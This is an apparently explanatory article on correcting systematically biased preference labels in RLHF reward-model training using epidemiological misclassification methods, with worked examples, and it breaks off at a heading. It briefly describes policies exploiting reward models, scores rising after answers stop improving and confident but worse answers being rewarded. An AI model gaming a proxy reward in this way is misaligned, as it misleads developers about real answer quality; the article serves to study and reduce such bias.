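# Correcting systematically biased feedback labels when training reward models

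## What a preference label measures and how it can be wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements about which answers are better. Developers use it when they cannot write down what they want as a rule. Few people could specify a warm tone or the right amount of detail, but most can compare two answers and pick one. A preference label records which of two responses to a prompt a rater chose, where the rater may be a person or another AI model. Developers use many of these labels to train a reward model, which gives each response a score, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

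Preference labels are often wrong, sometimes systematically. If raters tend to pick the longer of two answers even when it is worse, the reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores, and the language model learns to write them. Epidemiologists have long worked on the same kind of problem in studies where records of who fell ill contain more errors for some groups than for others. Their definitions and formulas apply to preference labels with little change.

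RLHF is now one part of post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training into fine-tuning on example answers, preference fine-tuning (which includes RLHF), and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is right. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends using such a program wherever a task allows it, because it returns the same score every time, uses almost no compute, and is harder for a language model to exploit than a learned approximation. Programs mostly can't check open-ended helpfulness, so some developers now use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that an AI judge assesses and combines into a score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that the reward then depends strongly on the quality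 of the judge. AI can also replace human raters in producing preference data. Lambert reports that AI-written preference data perform about as well as human data in academic work, but that the leading laboratories still treat human data as a competitive advantage.

### From labels to a trained model

The pipeline has three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model until it answers questions instead of continuing the text. They then show raters two responses to each prompt, record which one the raters prefer, and fit a reward model to these choices. Finally, they train the language model, now usually called the policy, with reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty that keeps the policy close to the model from the first step.

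A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of a response into a single number. To connect those numbers with raters' choices, developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the log-odds of choosing one response over another equal the difference of their rewards. A response that scores one point higher than its rival should win about 73% of the time. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising the following loss, averaged over all the labelled pairs:

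loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward model's score for a response to the given prompt. The loss is small when the chosen response scores far above the rejected one and large when the order is reversed. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. The "chosen" response is the one a rater chose, and the formula contains no term for its quality.

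The simplest possible reward model gives a fixed bonus w to any response with a certain feature and ignores everything else. If raters pick the response with the feature in a share s of the pairs, the average loss is −s·log σ(w) − (1 − s)·log σ(−w). The derivative with respect to w is σ(w) − s, so the loss is lowest where σ(w) = s. The learned bonus is therefore w = log(s/(1 − s)), the log-odds of the raters' choices. Real reward models combine many features, but a sufficiently flexible one still fits the raters' choice rates in every group of pairs it can distinguish, regardless of what produced those rates.

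Even a small bonus matters, because the policy can get it on every prompt by adding the feature. Lambert says training can go too far, with the score still rising after the answers have stopped improving, because the reward signal is at best a proxy for the real objective.

### The label as an outcome measured with error

A preference label records a comparative judgement that someone made in a particular situation. It does not directly measure output quality, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. The label can also differ from the rater's judgement without the rater noticing. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI responses and then justify their choices, but on some trials secretly showed them the response they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps.

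More often, the judgement itself is wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several common sources of error in preference data, including longer answers that look more helpful, raters who prefer fluent wrong answers to clumsy right ones, and annotators whose standards drift over time. A cue is a feature that may sway raters independently of quality. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined five cues: length, list-like structure, technical jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. The reward models and AI judges in its experiments preferred the more structured response 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time.

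These figures do not show that the labels are wrong, since a structured answer may well be better. To judge a label wrong, we need something to compare it with. In epidemiology, the true label, Y, is whether a person really has a condition, and the observed label, Y*, is what a test, diagnosis code or questionnaire recorded. Researchers seldom have Y, so they compare Y* with a reference label, a better but more expensive measurement that stands in for Y. For example, *Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes* compared what 11,180 Americans called themselves with what they reported eating in 24-hour dietary recalls. Of the 2.2% who said they were vegetarian, 68% reported eating meat, poultry or fish. The recall is the better measure, but it still relies on memory and covers only a short period. Any reference label needs to be checked for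 such limitations.

For preference labels, Y is the response that is truly better by the standard the developer cares about, Y* is the rater's choice, and the reference label might be the verdict of an expert with time to check the facts. This assumes that one response really is better. van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, a guide to misconceptions about measurement error, make the same assumption for medicine and warn that it may fail for complex diseases. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, find the assumption plausible when two responses differ clearly in quality, but much less plausible for questions of value, where a rater may have no settled preference.

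Sensitivity and specificity measure how accurate a yes-or-no label is. Sensitivity (Se) is the chance that the observed label is positive when the true label is positive. Specificity (Sp) is the chance that the observed label is negative when the true label is negative. In the vegetarian study, self-description had a sensitivity of 32% and a specificity of 98%, so only 32% of people who met the study's standard for a vegetarian diet called themselves vegetarian, as did 2% of people who did not meet it.

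In medical testing, a positive case is a patient who has the disease, but pairs of responses have no natural positive case because which response is called A and which B is arbitrary. For pairs in which one response has more of the cue than the other, we can define a positive case as one where the response with more of the cue is better. Sensitivity is then the probability that raters choose that response when it is better, and specificity is the probability that they reject it when it is worse.

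Error is nondifferential when its rates are the same whatever the features of the item. In van Smeden and colleagues' definition, the chance of recording an outcome correctly, given the true outcome, does not depend on the exposure (the suspected cause under study) or, in a broader version, on any other characteristic of the person. Error is differential when the rates do vary, and for preference labels they may vary with the responses, the question or the rater. For example, raters who get 5% of easy arithmetic comparisons wrong and 30% of hard ones make differential errors. Those errors need not favour one kind of response, since the raters may be as likely to wrongly prefer a long answer as a short one.

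Directional error is differential error that favours one kind of response, so sensitivity and specificity differ for pairs with a cue. For example, a rater who accepts confident answers nearly always when they are right and often when they are wrong has high sensitivity and low specificity.

Medicine has a similar problem when doctors are more likely to detect a disease in one group than in another. The course chapter *Misclassification* reworks a Mayo Clinic study of heart-attack patients, in which 28 of 228 patients who developed heart failure were later diagnosed with cancer, compared with 70 of 853 who did not develop it. The odds ratio, the odds of cancer in the first group divided by the odds in the second, was 1.57. But the clinic saw its heart-failure patients regularly, while community doctors followed the rest, so cancers in the heart-failure group were more likely to be detected.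 If the clinic caught 90% of cancers and the community doctors 80%, with no false diagnoses in either group, the odds ratio falls to 1.38. These percentages are reasonable guesses rather than measurements, but if they are right, part of the apparent effect of heart failure is due to closer monitoring.

### The formula and its inverse

Let p be the share of pairs in which the cued response is truly better, and p* the share in which raters choose it. Raters can arrive at the cued response in two ways. It is better and they recognise this, which happens in a share Se·p of all pairs, or it is worse and they choose it anyway, which happens in a share (1 − Sp)(1 − p). Adding the two gives

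p* = Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

The same equation converts the true prevalence of a disease into the prevalence a study will record. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* applies it to diagnosis codes in hospital records, with a true prevalence of 10%, a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9. The codes correctly identify 7% of the population as having the disease and wrongly identify another 9%, so the recorded prevalence is 16%. More than half of the recorded cases are false positives, despite the seemingly high specificity.

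To go the other way, multiply out the right-hand side to get p* = p(Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp), and solve for p:

p = (p* + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula, named after the two epidemiologists who published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which describes the frequency of positive tests as a bad estimate of prevalence. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues apply it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate study had checked the test against a laboratory assay and found a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969. With these values, the formula gives an estimated prevalence of 2.4%.

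Correcting the estimate makes it less precise. The corrected estimate had a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself, mainly because specificity was measured in only 32 women without HIV. Even with perfectly known error rates, dividing by Se + Sp − 1 amplifies the sampling noise along with the signal. The formula cannot be used when Se + Sp = 1, because raters then choose the cued response equally often whether it is better or worse, and their choices carry no information about p. Edwards and colleagues also note that some assumed error rates can be ruled out because they imply a share below zero or above one. For example, if raters choose the cued response 60% of the time, a sensitivity of 0.55 and a specificity of 0.9 would imply a true share of 111%.

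When sensitivity and specificity are equal, error does something quite mild. Call their common value q. The first formula then simplifies to

p* − ½ = (2q − 1)(p − ½)

When q is above one half, the factor 2q − 1 lies between zero and one. The observed share moves towards one half without crossing it, so the reward model learns a preference that is too weak but has the right sign.

Randomly swapping labels weakens a reward model's learned preferences well before it reverses many of them. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected responses at random in a public preference dataset, at rates from 0 to 50%, and trained reward models on the results. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses halved at a swap rate of about 16% in a small reward model and about 33% in a larger one. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered pairwise accuracy, the usual measure of how often the reward model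 ranks a pair as the rater did, by only 0.9 of a percentage point.

### When the error has a direction

Now suppose the cue is a confident tone and p = 0.4. In 1,000 pairs, the more confident response is truly better in 400 and worse in 600, so confidence is a slightly bad sign. Raters prefer the more confident response in 90% of the pairs where it is better (Se = 0.9), but reject it in only 60% of the pairs where it is worse (Sp = 0.6).

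| | Raters choose the cued response | Raters choose the other response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cued response truly better | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Cued response truly worse | 240 | 360 | 600 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The raters wrongly reject the confident response 40 times and wrongly choose it 240 times. The net gain of 200 pairs raises its share from 40% to 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the true log-odds are log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41 and the learned log-odds are log(0.6/0.4) = +0.41. The reward model therefore adds reward for confidence when it should subtract the same amount, and the policy trained on that reward becomes more confident in tone but gives worse answers.

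The reward model learns the wrong sign because the raters' errors mostly favour the confident response, not because there are too many errors. The raters are right in 720 of 1,000 pairs. If they had been right 72% of the time in both rows of the table, they would have chosen the confident response in 45.6% of pairs, and the learned log-odds would have been −0.18, which is too weak but has the correct sign. With the rates in the table, raters choose the confident response in most pairs whenever it is truly better in more than 20% of them, so the reward model learns the wrong sign for any true share between 20% and 50%.

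A larger dataset makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias. The belief that it does is the first misconception van Smeden and colleagues list. With 1,000 labelled pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the raters' choice rate runs from about 57% to 63%. With 100,000 pairs, it runs from 59.7% to 60.3%. Both intervals exclude the true value of 40%.

Adding raters can make labels more accurate without reducing their bias towards confident responses. Suppose three raters with independent errors judge each pair, and the majority vote becomes the label. The majority chooses the confident response 97% of the time when it is better and rejects it 65% of the time when it is worse, so agreement with the truth rises from 72% to 78%. But the majority still chooses the confident response in 60% of pairs. Both kinds of error fall by the same number of pairs, so the confident responses'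 net gain remains 200 per 1,000. A very large panel would get most pairs right, because each rater is right more often than not even when the confident response is worse. This requires independent errors, however. If the same persuasive wrong answers fool nearly everybody, additional raters will mostly repeat the mistake. Discussing raters under strain, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk similarly distinguish independent effects centred on a stable target, which average out as labels accumulate, from a persistent shift in one direction, which can survive the averaging.

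### Correcting with the wrong error rates

With the correct sensitivity (0.9) and specificity (0.6), the Rogan–Gladen formula corrects the observed proportion of 0.6 to (0.6 + 0.6 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.4. Dividing by 0.5 doubles the standard error, which is tolerable in a reasonably large dataset, but the sensitivity and specificity are hard to know.

Suppose that an audit has experts re-judge a sample of the pairs and reports only how often they agree with the raters. Figures of this kind exist for real preference data. Wu cites 63% agreement between researchers and annotators for the dataset he used, and his own participants agreed with its labels 56% of the time. In the worked example the figure is 72%. A developer who reads this as a uniform 28% flip rate will set both sensitivity and specificity to 0.72 and compute

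(0.6 + 0.72 − 1)/(0.72 + 0.72 − 1) = 0.73

The true share is 0.4 and the uncorrected share was 0.6. The correction moved the estimate further from the truth, raising the log-odds from +0.41 to +0.98. Uniform flips can only pull a share towards one half, so correcting for them can only push it further from one half, on whichever side it already lies. When directional error has put the observed share on the wrong side of one half, the correction increases the error.

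The developer also could not have worked out from the 72% agreement rate how often the confident response was truly better. At that rate, 280 of every 1,000 labels are wrong, and 600 labels favour the confident response. If all 280 wrong labels favoured the confident response, it would truly be better in 600 − 280 = 320 pairs. If they all favoured the other response, it would be better in 600 + 280 = 880. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 32% to 88%.

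An overall error rate is also a poor guide to harm because the effect of errors depends on which pairs are mislabelled. In a further experiment, Wu reversed 30% of the labels, either in the pairs where the preference was clearest or in those where it was closest. Reversing the clear pairs flipped 23% of the small reward model's preferences, while reversing the close pairs flipped 40%, nearly as many as swapping half of all labels at random. These errors were differential, although they favoured no particular cue.

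The formula requires separate agreement rates for pairs in which the experts prefer the cued response (90%) and pairs in which they prefer the other (60%). The experts in the worked example have already made the judgements needed to calculate both rates, so the audit only has to report them separately. Epidemiologists call the part of a dataset that has both the observed label and a reference label a validation subsample. Without one, they can still recompute a result under a range of assumed error rates, which is called quantitative bias analysis.

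The accuracy of such an analysis depends on correctly assuming which groups share the same error rates. In 2014 Johnson, Flanders and colleagues tested this on 10,000 simulated people in *Potential sensitivity of bias analysis results to incorrect assumptions*. The errors were in the exposure rather than the outcome, but the correction inverts the same kind of table. Exposure had no effect on disease, so the true odds ratio was 1.00. The researchers then added errors to the exposure records, setting sensitivity and specificity both to 0.95 for people with the disease and 0.90 for people without it. The resulting odds ratio was 0.75, as if exposure protected against disease. A correction that assumed the same error rates for everyone moved it to 0.56, while one that correctly modeled the difference between the two groups gave 1.01.

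A gap of five percentage points in accuracy was enough to make that correction worse than no correction. Johnson and colleagues had allowed for uncertainty in the error rates by drawing them at random 10,000 times from a range around their best values. The typical result was still wrong because the range was built around a mistaken assumption.

They found the same in survey data on 8,123 American women, using obesity as the exposure and diabetes as the outcome. Measured height and weight gave an odds ratio of 6.06, and self-reported height and weight gave 5.53. They corrected the self-reports with error rates from five published studies, none of which gave separate figures for women with diabetes. When they made incorrect assumptions about who misreported more, the corrected odds ratios were 1.26 to 1.55 times the true value, while the uncorrected one was only 9% too low. The borrowed rates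 had a problem of transportability, which is whether error rates measured in one set of people or items hold in another. In this survey, self-reports identified 92% of the obese women who had diabetes and 83% of those who did not. The best correction assumed, roughly in line with this, that women with diabetes reported more accurately, and it gave an odds ratio of 6.39.

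## A drug trial that corrected its outcomes with a validated subsample

Researchers who validate some of their own records can estimate error rates from those records instead of borrowing them from another population. Edwards (2013), in *Methods to account for outcome misclassification in epidemiology*, tried this on a drug trial that already had good outcome data for everyone, so the corrected results could be checked. The trial, the Herpetic Eye Disease Study, examined whether the antiviral drug acyclovir prevented herpes infections of the eye from coming back. American patients who had recently had such an infection took either acyclovir or a placebo for 12 months.

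Of the 703 patients, 308 kept a weekly diary in which they noted symptoms and recurrences. Ophthalmologists also examined these patients' eyes at five planned visits and when symptoms appeared. Edwards used the physician's diagnosis as the reference label and the diary as the observed label. Of the 64 patients with a diagnosed recurrence, only 24 had reported one, and another 21 patients reported recurrences that no physician had diagnosed.

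Edwards then analyzed the data as if physicians had diagnosed only a random 91 patients (30%) and the rest had only their diaries. The table compares estimates of acyclovir's effect, adjusted for characteristics such as age and previous recurrences. An odds ratio below 1 means fewer recurrences with acyclovir.

| Analysis | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Standard error of log odds ratio |
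|---|---|---|---|
| Physician diagnosis for all 308 | 0.62 | 0.35–1.09 | 0.29 |
| Self-report for all 308 | 0.90 | 0.47–1.73 | 0.33 |
| Physician diagnosis for the 91 only | 0.57 | 0.20–1.59 | 0.52 |
| Maximum likelihood, same error rates in both arms | 0.62 | 0.26–1.53 | 0.46 |
| Maximum likelihood, error rates differ by arm | 0.59 | 0.22–1.55 | 0.49 |
| Multiple imputation, same error rates in both arms | 0.60 | 0.24–1.51 | 0.47 |
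| Multiple imputation, error rates differ by arm | 0.62 | 0.24–1.61 | 0.49 |

Most of the drug's apparent benefit disappeared when outcomes were self-reported, and both correction methods recovered it. Their closeness to 0.62 was partly luck, since another random 91 patients could easily have given 0.45 or 0.85. The corrections were only slightly more precise than using the validated patients' diagnoses alone. Adding the other 217 patients' diaries reduced the standard error from 0.52 to 0.46, about as much as diagnosing 25 more patients would have. Edwards expects larger gains when the observed label is more accurate or the validated share is smaller.

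The better evidence comes from simulations. Edwards generated 10,000 trials for each of 15 scenarios with a true odds ratio of 0.5. In one scenario, with 1,000 patients and about 300 of them validated, self-report had a sensitivity of 0.3 in both arms. The uncorrected analysis gave a typical odds ratio of 0.83, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in only 20% of trials. When sensitivity was 0.7 with the drug and 0.5 with the placebo, the typical odds ratio was 0.91 and the intervals contained the true value in 4% of trials. Maximum likelihood had almost no bias in either scenario, and its intervals contained the true value 95% of the time. Multiple imputation did about as well.

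With about 100 validated patients out of 1,000, however, the uncorrected estimates had a lower mean squared error (squared bias plus variance) than the maximum likelihood estimates, because they varied less despite being biased. With about 300 validated patients, maximum likelihood had the lower error in every scenario. Edwards generated the data from the same kind of model that the corrections fit, so all of these results assume that the statistical models are right.

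### Error rates that differ between treatment arms

Both correction methods allow error rates to differ between the treatment arms, and they may have differed in this trial. Patients on acyclovir reported 12 of 26 diagnosed recurrences (46%), while patients on the placebo reported 12 of 38 (32%). Specificity was 92% on acyclovir and 90% on the placebo. With so few recurrences, the difference in sensitivity could be due to chance, but ignoring it can change the result considerably. The Rogan–Gladen formula, applied to the diary counts of all 308 patients with each arm's own error rates, gives an unadjusted odds ratio of 0.61, the same as the physicians' diagnoses give. With one pooled sensitivity and specificity for both arms, it gives 0.84.

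In the table above, the same assumption changed the results by only 0.02 or 0.03. The Rogan–Gladen calculation uses only the diaries and error rates. Maximum likelihood and multiple imputation also use the 91 diagnoses directly, and those diagnoses supplied most of the information.

### Maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood looks for the values of a model's unknown quantities that make the recorded data most probable. Here the model has two parts. One describes how the true outcome Y depends on treatment x, and the other describes how the observed label Y* depends on the true outcome and possibly on treatment:

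P(Y = 1 | x) = σ(α + βx)

P(Y* = 1 | Y, x) = σ(γ₀ + γ₁Y + γ₂x)

The odds ratio for the drug is e^β. Setting Y = 1 in the second equation gives the sensitivity, and setting Y = 0 gives one minus the specificity. If γ₂ = 0, the error rates are the same in both arms. Age and other patient characteristics enter as further terms.

A validated patient has both labels, and the probability of seeing that combination is

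P(Y* | Y, x) · P(Y | x)

For a patient with only a diary, Y could be either value, so the probability of the diary entry is the sum over both:

P(Y* | Y = 1, x) · P(Y = 1 | x) + P(Y* | Y = 0, x) · P(Y = 0 | x)

For example, a placebo patient might have a 25% chance of a recurrence, and self-reports might have a sensitivity of 0.32 and a specificity of 0.90. A validated patient then has both a diagnosis and a self-report with probability 0.32 × 0.25 = 0.08. An unvalidated patient reports a recurrence with probability 0.08 + 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.155, so only about half of such reports are correct. A computer multiplies the probabilities for all 308 patients and adjusts α, β and the γs together to maximize the product. The validated patients largely determine the γs, which determine how much weight an unvalidated report gets.

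Quantitative bias analysis can use the same kind of likelihood, with assumed error rates in place of validated records. Edwards did this for 3,072 textile workers exposed to asbestos, whose death certificates may have misstated the cause of death. Without correction, the estimated rate of lung cancer death rose by a factor of 1.94 for each 100 units of exposure. Assuming a specificity of 0.98 raised this factor to about 2.0, and assuming 0.90 raised it to about 3.0. Lowering the assumed sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.6 changed it very little. The certificates recorded 198 lung cancer deaths and 1,763 deaths from other causes, so even a small false-positive rate among the other deaths would account for many of the recorded lung cancers. The textbook chapter *Outcome misclassification* describes a Bayesian version, in which the analyst gives each error rate a range of plausible values, separately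 for exposed and unexposed people if necessary.

Error rates can also depend on more than treatment. In *Validation Data-Based Adjustments for Outcome Misclassification in Logistic Regression*, Lyles, Tang and colleagues (2011) added terms to the second equation so that sensitivity and specificity could vary with several patient characteristics. Using data from the HIV Epidemiology Research Study, they showed that the error rates depended on such characteristics and that the correction had to account for this. In *Analysis of Data with Complex Misclassification in Response or Predictor Variables*, Tang (2012) tested the simpler assumption of nondifferential error on the same study's records of bacterial vaginosis, a vaginal infection, and rejected it (p = 0.002).

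If a characteristic affects the error rates but is missing from the error model, the analysis treats the resulting differences between patients' labels as differences in the true outcome.

### Multiple imputation

Multiple imputation fills in the missing reference labels many times. Edwards first used the 91 validated patients to fit a logistic regression that predicts the physician's diagnosis from the self-report, treatment and other characteristics. The method then draws a new set of coefficients at random from their estimated distribution to reflect the uncertainty in the regression. It uses these coefficients to calculate each unvalidated patient's probability of a recurrence, then randomly assigns a yes or no with that probability. Validated patients keep their real diagnoses.

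Edwards repeated the draw and the coin tosses 40 times, estimated the odds ratio in each completed dataset and averaged the logarithms. The variance of the final estimate combines the average variance within the datasets, W, with the variance between their estimates, B:

total variance = W + (1 + 1/40) · B

An analyst who filled in each diagnosis only once would leave out B and report too narrow an interval.

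Maximum likelihood models the observed label given the true one, whereas imputation predicts the true label from the observed one and so relies on predictive values. The positive predictive value is the chance that a recorded positive is real, and the negative predictive value is the same for a recorded negative. If error is nondifferential, meaning the error rates are the same across arms, the logistic regression needs separate terms for self-report and treatment but no interaction between them. Edwards added the interaction to let the error rates differ by arm. With so few validated patients, some combinations of treatment and self-report may contain almost only one outcome, which can push ordinary logistic coefficients towards infinity. Edwards therefore used Firth's correction, a standard adjustment that keeps them finite.

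Imputation is easier than maximum likelihood to run in ordinary software, and the completed datasets can go into any later analysis. Edwards also used them to estimate risk ratios, with similar success. In the simulations, maximum likelihood detected the drug's effect slightly more often.

### The same likelihood for a reward model

For preference labels, the Bradley–Terry model replaces the regression for the true outcome. Let Y = 1 mean that the cued response is truly better, and let π = σ( r(cued) − r(other) ) be the probability that the reward model assigns to this. Let c be the difference between the two responses in the amount of the cue. A pair without a reference label then adds one of two terms to the training loss:

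raters chose the cued response: −log[ Se(c)·π + (1 − Sp(c))·(1 − π) ]

raters chose the other response: −log[ (1 − Se(c))·π + Sp(c)·(1 − π) ]

If both error rates are zero, these terms become the ordinary reward-model loss. A pair with a reference label adds −log π or −log(1 − π), depending on the expert's verdict, plus the negative log of the probability of the rater's choice given that verdict.

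A simple model for the raters' errors needs only two numbers:

P(raters choose the cued response | Y, c) = σ( a(2Y − 1) + b·c )

Here a measures how well raters recognise quality, and b how strongly the cue sways them. When the two responses have the same amount of the cue, c = 0 and sensitivity equals specificity, because the cue favours neither response. Setting c = 1, a = 1.30 and b = 0.90 reproduces the sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.6 from the earlier example of confident answers. Developers could add terms for the difficulty of the question or the identity of the rater, as Lyles and colleagues added patient characteristics.

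The corrected loss reduces the effect of labels that are probably wrong. Suppose the reward model gives a confident response a 10% chance of being better, but the raters chose it. The ordinary loss pushes the score difference up with a gradient of size 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If raters choose the confident response 90% of the time when it is better and 40% of the time when it is worse, the chance that they were right is 0.9 × 0.1/(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.2, and the corrected loss has a gradient of size 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1.

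The same mathematics applies to a neural network, but several things become harder. In the example, raters chose the confident response in 60% of pairs. Either they were always right and the confident response was better 60% of the time, or they had the error rates above and it was better 40% of the time. A flexible reward model can represent both situations, and the unvalidated labels fit both equally well, so distinguishing them requires the reference labels.

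Neural networks can also memorise their training labels. If the developer estimates the raters' sensitivity and specificity while training the reward model, a model that has become overconfident about its training pairs will distort those estimates by making raters who disagree with it look less accurate than they are. It is safer to estimate the error rates first, by comparing raters with experts, and then hold them fixed during training. The developer should then retrain with other plausible rates, because a single run does not account for the uncertainty in them.

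The trial needed to estimate only one coefficient, β, and the same calculation gave its standard error. A reward model has no single coefficient of interest, so measuring its uncertainty usually means training it several times on resampled data. Multiple imputation would also require training a separate reward model on each completed dataset. The developer would then have to average the score differences that the networks assign to each pair, rather than average their weights as Edwards averaged log odds ratios, because two networks can give the same scores with very different weights.

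The correction covers only the cues in the error model. If raters also favour answers with many headings but the error model includes only confidence, the reward model still learns their preference for headings. Edwards similarly warns that both methods depend on a correct model of how the observed label relates to the reference label. An alternative is to adjust the training loss by the average discrepancy measured on the reference-labelled pairs, without modelling the raters' errors.

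### Choosing which pairs to validate

Fox, Lash and Bodnar (2020), in *Common misconceptions about validation studies*, point out that how researchers draw a validation subsample determines which accuracy measures they can estimate from it. A simple random sample gives valid estimates of sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values. If researchers sample by the observed label, for example by taking equal numbers of recorded positives and negatives, the predictive values are still valid, but simple counts no longer give the right sensitivity and specificity. If they sample by the true label, simple counts give valid sensitivity and specificity but not valid predictive values. Developers can sample by the true label only if they know the better response in advance, as when they plant pairs with known answers among the raters' tasks.

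The earlier example shows how much damage this mistake can do. Raters chose the confident response in 600 of 1,000 pairs and the other response in 400. Suppose experts check 200 pairs from each group:

| | Experts prefer the confident response | Experts prefer the other response |
|---|---|---|
| Raters chose the confident response | 120 | 80 |
| Raters chose the other response | 20 | 180 |

Unweighted counts give a sensitivity of 120/140 = 0.86 and a specificity of 180/260 = 0.69, instead of 0.9 and 0.6. With these values, the Rogan–Gladen formula estimates that the confident response is better in 53% of pairs, when the true share is 40%. Weighting each pair by the number of pairs it represents, which is 3 in the top row and 2 in the bottom row, brings the estimates back to 0.9 and 0.6. The predictive values need no weights. The experts preferred the confident response in 60% of the top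 row and 10% of the bottom row, so the overall share is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4.

Sampling by observed label is useful when one outcome is rare. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* considers a program that searches hospital records for a disease that 2% of patients have. A random sample of 500 patients would contain about ten with the disease. If the program found nine of them, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would be 60%. Checking more of the patients the program flagged would bring more true cases into the sample. *Optimal multiwave validation of secondary use data with outcome and exposure misclassification* found that the most efficient designs oversampled the less common value of the error-prone label. For preference data, sampling by observed label helps most with cues that raters nearly always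 accept or nearly always reject.

Maximum likelihood and multiple imputation can both handle sampling records for validation by observed label, treatment or any other recorded characteristic, provided that the model includes that characteristic. Edwards's condition is that, given the observed label and the covariates, a record's chance of validation must not depend on its true label. A developer would break this rule by sending experts only the pairs that users had complained about, unless the model included the complaints. For pairs with the same rater label and cue, the chance of validation would then depend on whether the label was wrong.

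### Applying the results to other data

Predictive values often fail to carry over to new data because they depend on how common the positive outcome is. The positive predictive value is Se·p/(Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)), where p is the share of pairs in which the cued response is better. With a sensitivity (Se) of 0.9 and a specificity (Sp) of 0.6, the raters' choice of a confident response is right 60% of the time when p is 0.4, but only 20% of the time when p is 0.1. An imputation model fitted to pairs with p = 0.4 would fill in far too many positive labels for pairs with p = 0.1, even if the raters behaved the same way.

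Sensitivity and specificity do not depend directly on p, but they can change with the mix of items if the error is differential. Edwards, Cole and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Differential Outcome Misclassification Matter for Estimating Prevalence?*, used simulated datasets to study when an analyst must account for such differences to estimate an overall prevalence. Pooled error rates are enough to estimate a single overall share if the validation subsample is a random sample of the same data, because the pooled sensitivity and specificity then average over easy and hard items in the right proportions. The Rogan–Gladen formula holds exactly for these averages.

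Suppose half the pairs concern easy questions, where raters have a specificity of 0.8, and half concern hard ones, where it is 0.4. Sensitivity is 0.9 for both, and the confident response is better in 40% of pairs of each kind. Correcting with the pooled specificity of 0.6 gives the right overall share of 40%, but it gives 16% for the easy questions and 64% for the hard ones. A reward model that can distinguish easy questions from hard ones would learn to penalise confidence far too much on easy questions and to reward it on hard ones. The overall estimate would also be wrong if the mix changed. In a new batch with 80% hard questions, the pooled rates would give 54% instead of 40%.

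### How many reference labels are enough

Suppose a developer measures error rates on one batch of pairs and uses them to correct another. If experts judged the cued response worse in 200 pairs, and raters rejected it in 60% of them, the standard error of the specificity is √(0.6 × 0.4/200) = 0.035. The variance formula that Edwards and colleagues give for the Rogan–Gladen estimator multiplies this error by (1 − p)/(Se + Sp − 1), which is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 in the example. The uncertainty in specificity alone therefore adds about 0.04 to the standard error of the corrected share.

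To find 200 such pairs by random sampling, the experts would have to judge about 333 pairs, and the cued response would be better in about 133 of them. Estimating sensitivity from those 133 contributes another 0.02, and the sampling error in 10,000 rater labels contributes 0.01. Because these errors are independent, their squares add, and the total standard error is just under 0.05. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected share runs from about 31% to 49%, which is barely enough to establish that confidence is a bad sign. Halving the interval would take about four times as many expert judgements, and more rater labels would hardly help.

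The same 333 judgements give a much more precise estimate if they come from the dataset the developer wants to correct. The experts' judgements alone then estimate the share with a standard error of 0.027, without any correction formula. Combining them with the raters' labels through the predictive values lowers the standard error to 0.023. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives a larger standard error here because it uses the experts' judgements only to measure error rates and ignores the direct information they contain about the share.

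These figures are for one cue and one pair of error rates. Measuring specificity equally well for ten kinds of prompt would take 200 pairs of each kind in which the cued response is worse, or more than 3,000 expert judgements in total. A regression like the one Lyles and colleagues used can work with fewer judgements if we assume that a cue sways raters by a similar amount across prompts, and the expert judgements can also help check that assumption.

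## Estimating a model's accuracy with an imperfect AI judge

Developers often test a language model by asking another AI model, the judge, to mark its answers right or wrong. A judge can mark thousands of answers cheaply, but it makes mistakes, so the share it marks right usually differs from the model's true accuracy. People can check a few hundred of the same answers to measure those mistakes. This design resembles the drug trial's validated subsample, but estimating one rate is simpler than estimating the effect of a treatment.

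*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the Rogan–Gladen formula to estimate a model's true accuracy from the share of answers the judge marks right. The formula also needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which the paper takes from a human-labelled calibration set. For example, if the judge accepts 90% of right answers (its sensitivity), rejects 70% of wrong ones (its specificity) and marks 72% of all answers right, the estimated accuracy is (0.72 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.70. The same calculation works for a win rate, the share of comparisons in which people prefer a model's response to a rival's.

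### The confidence interval

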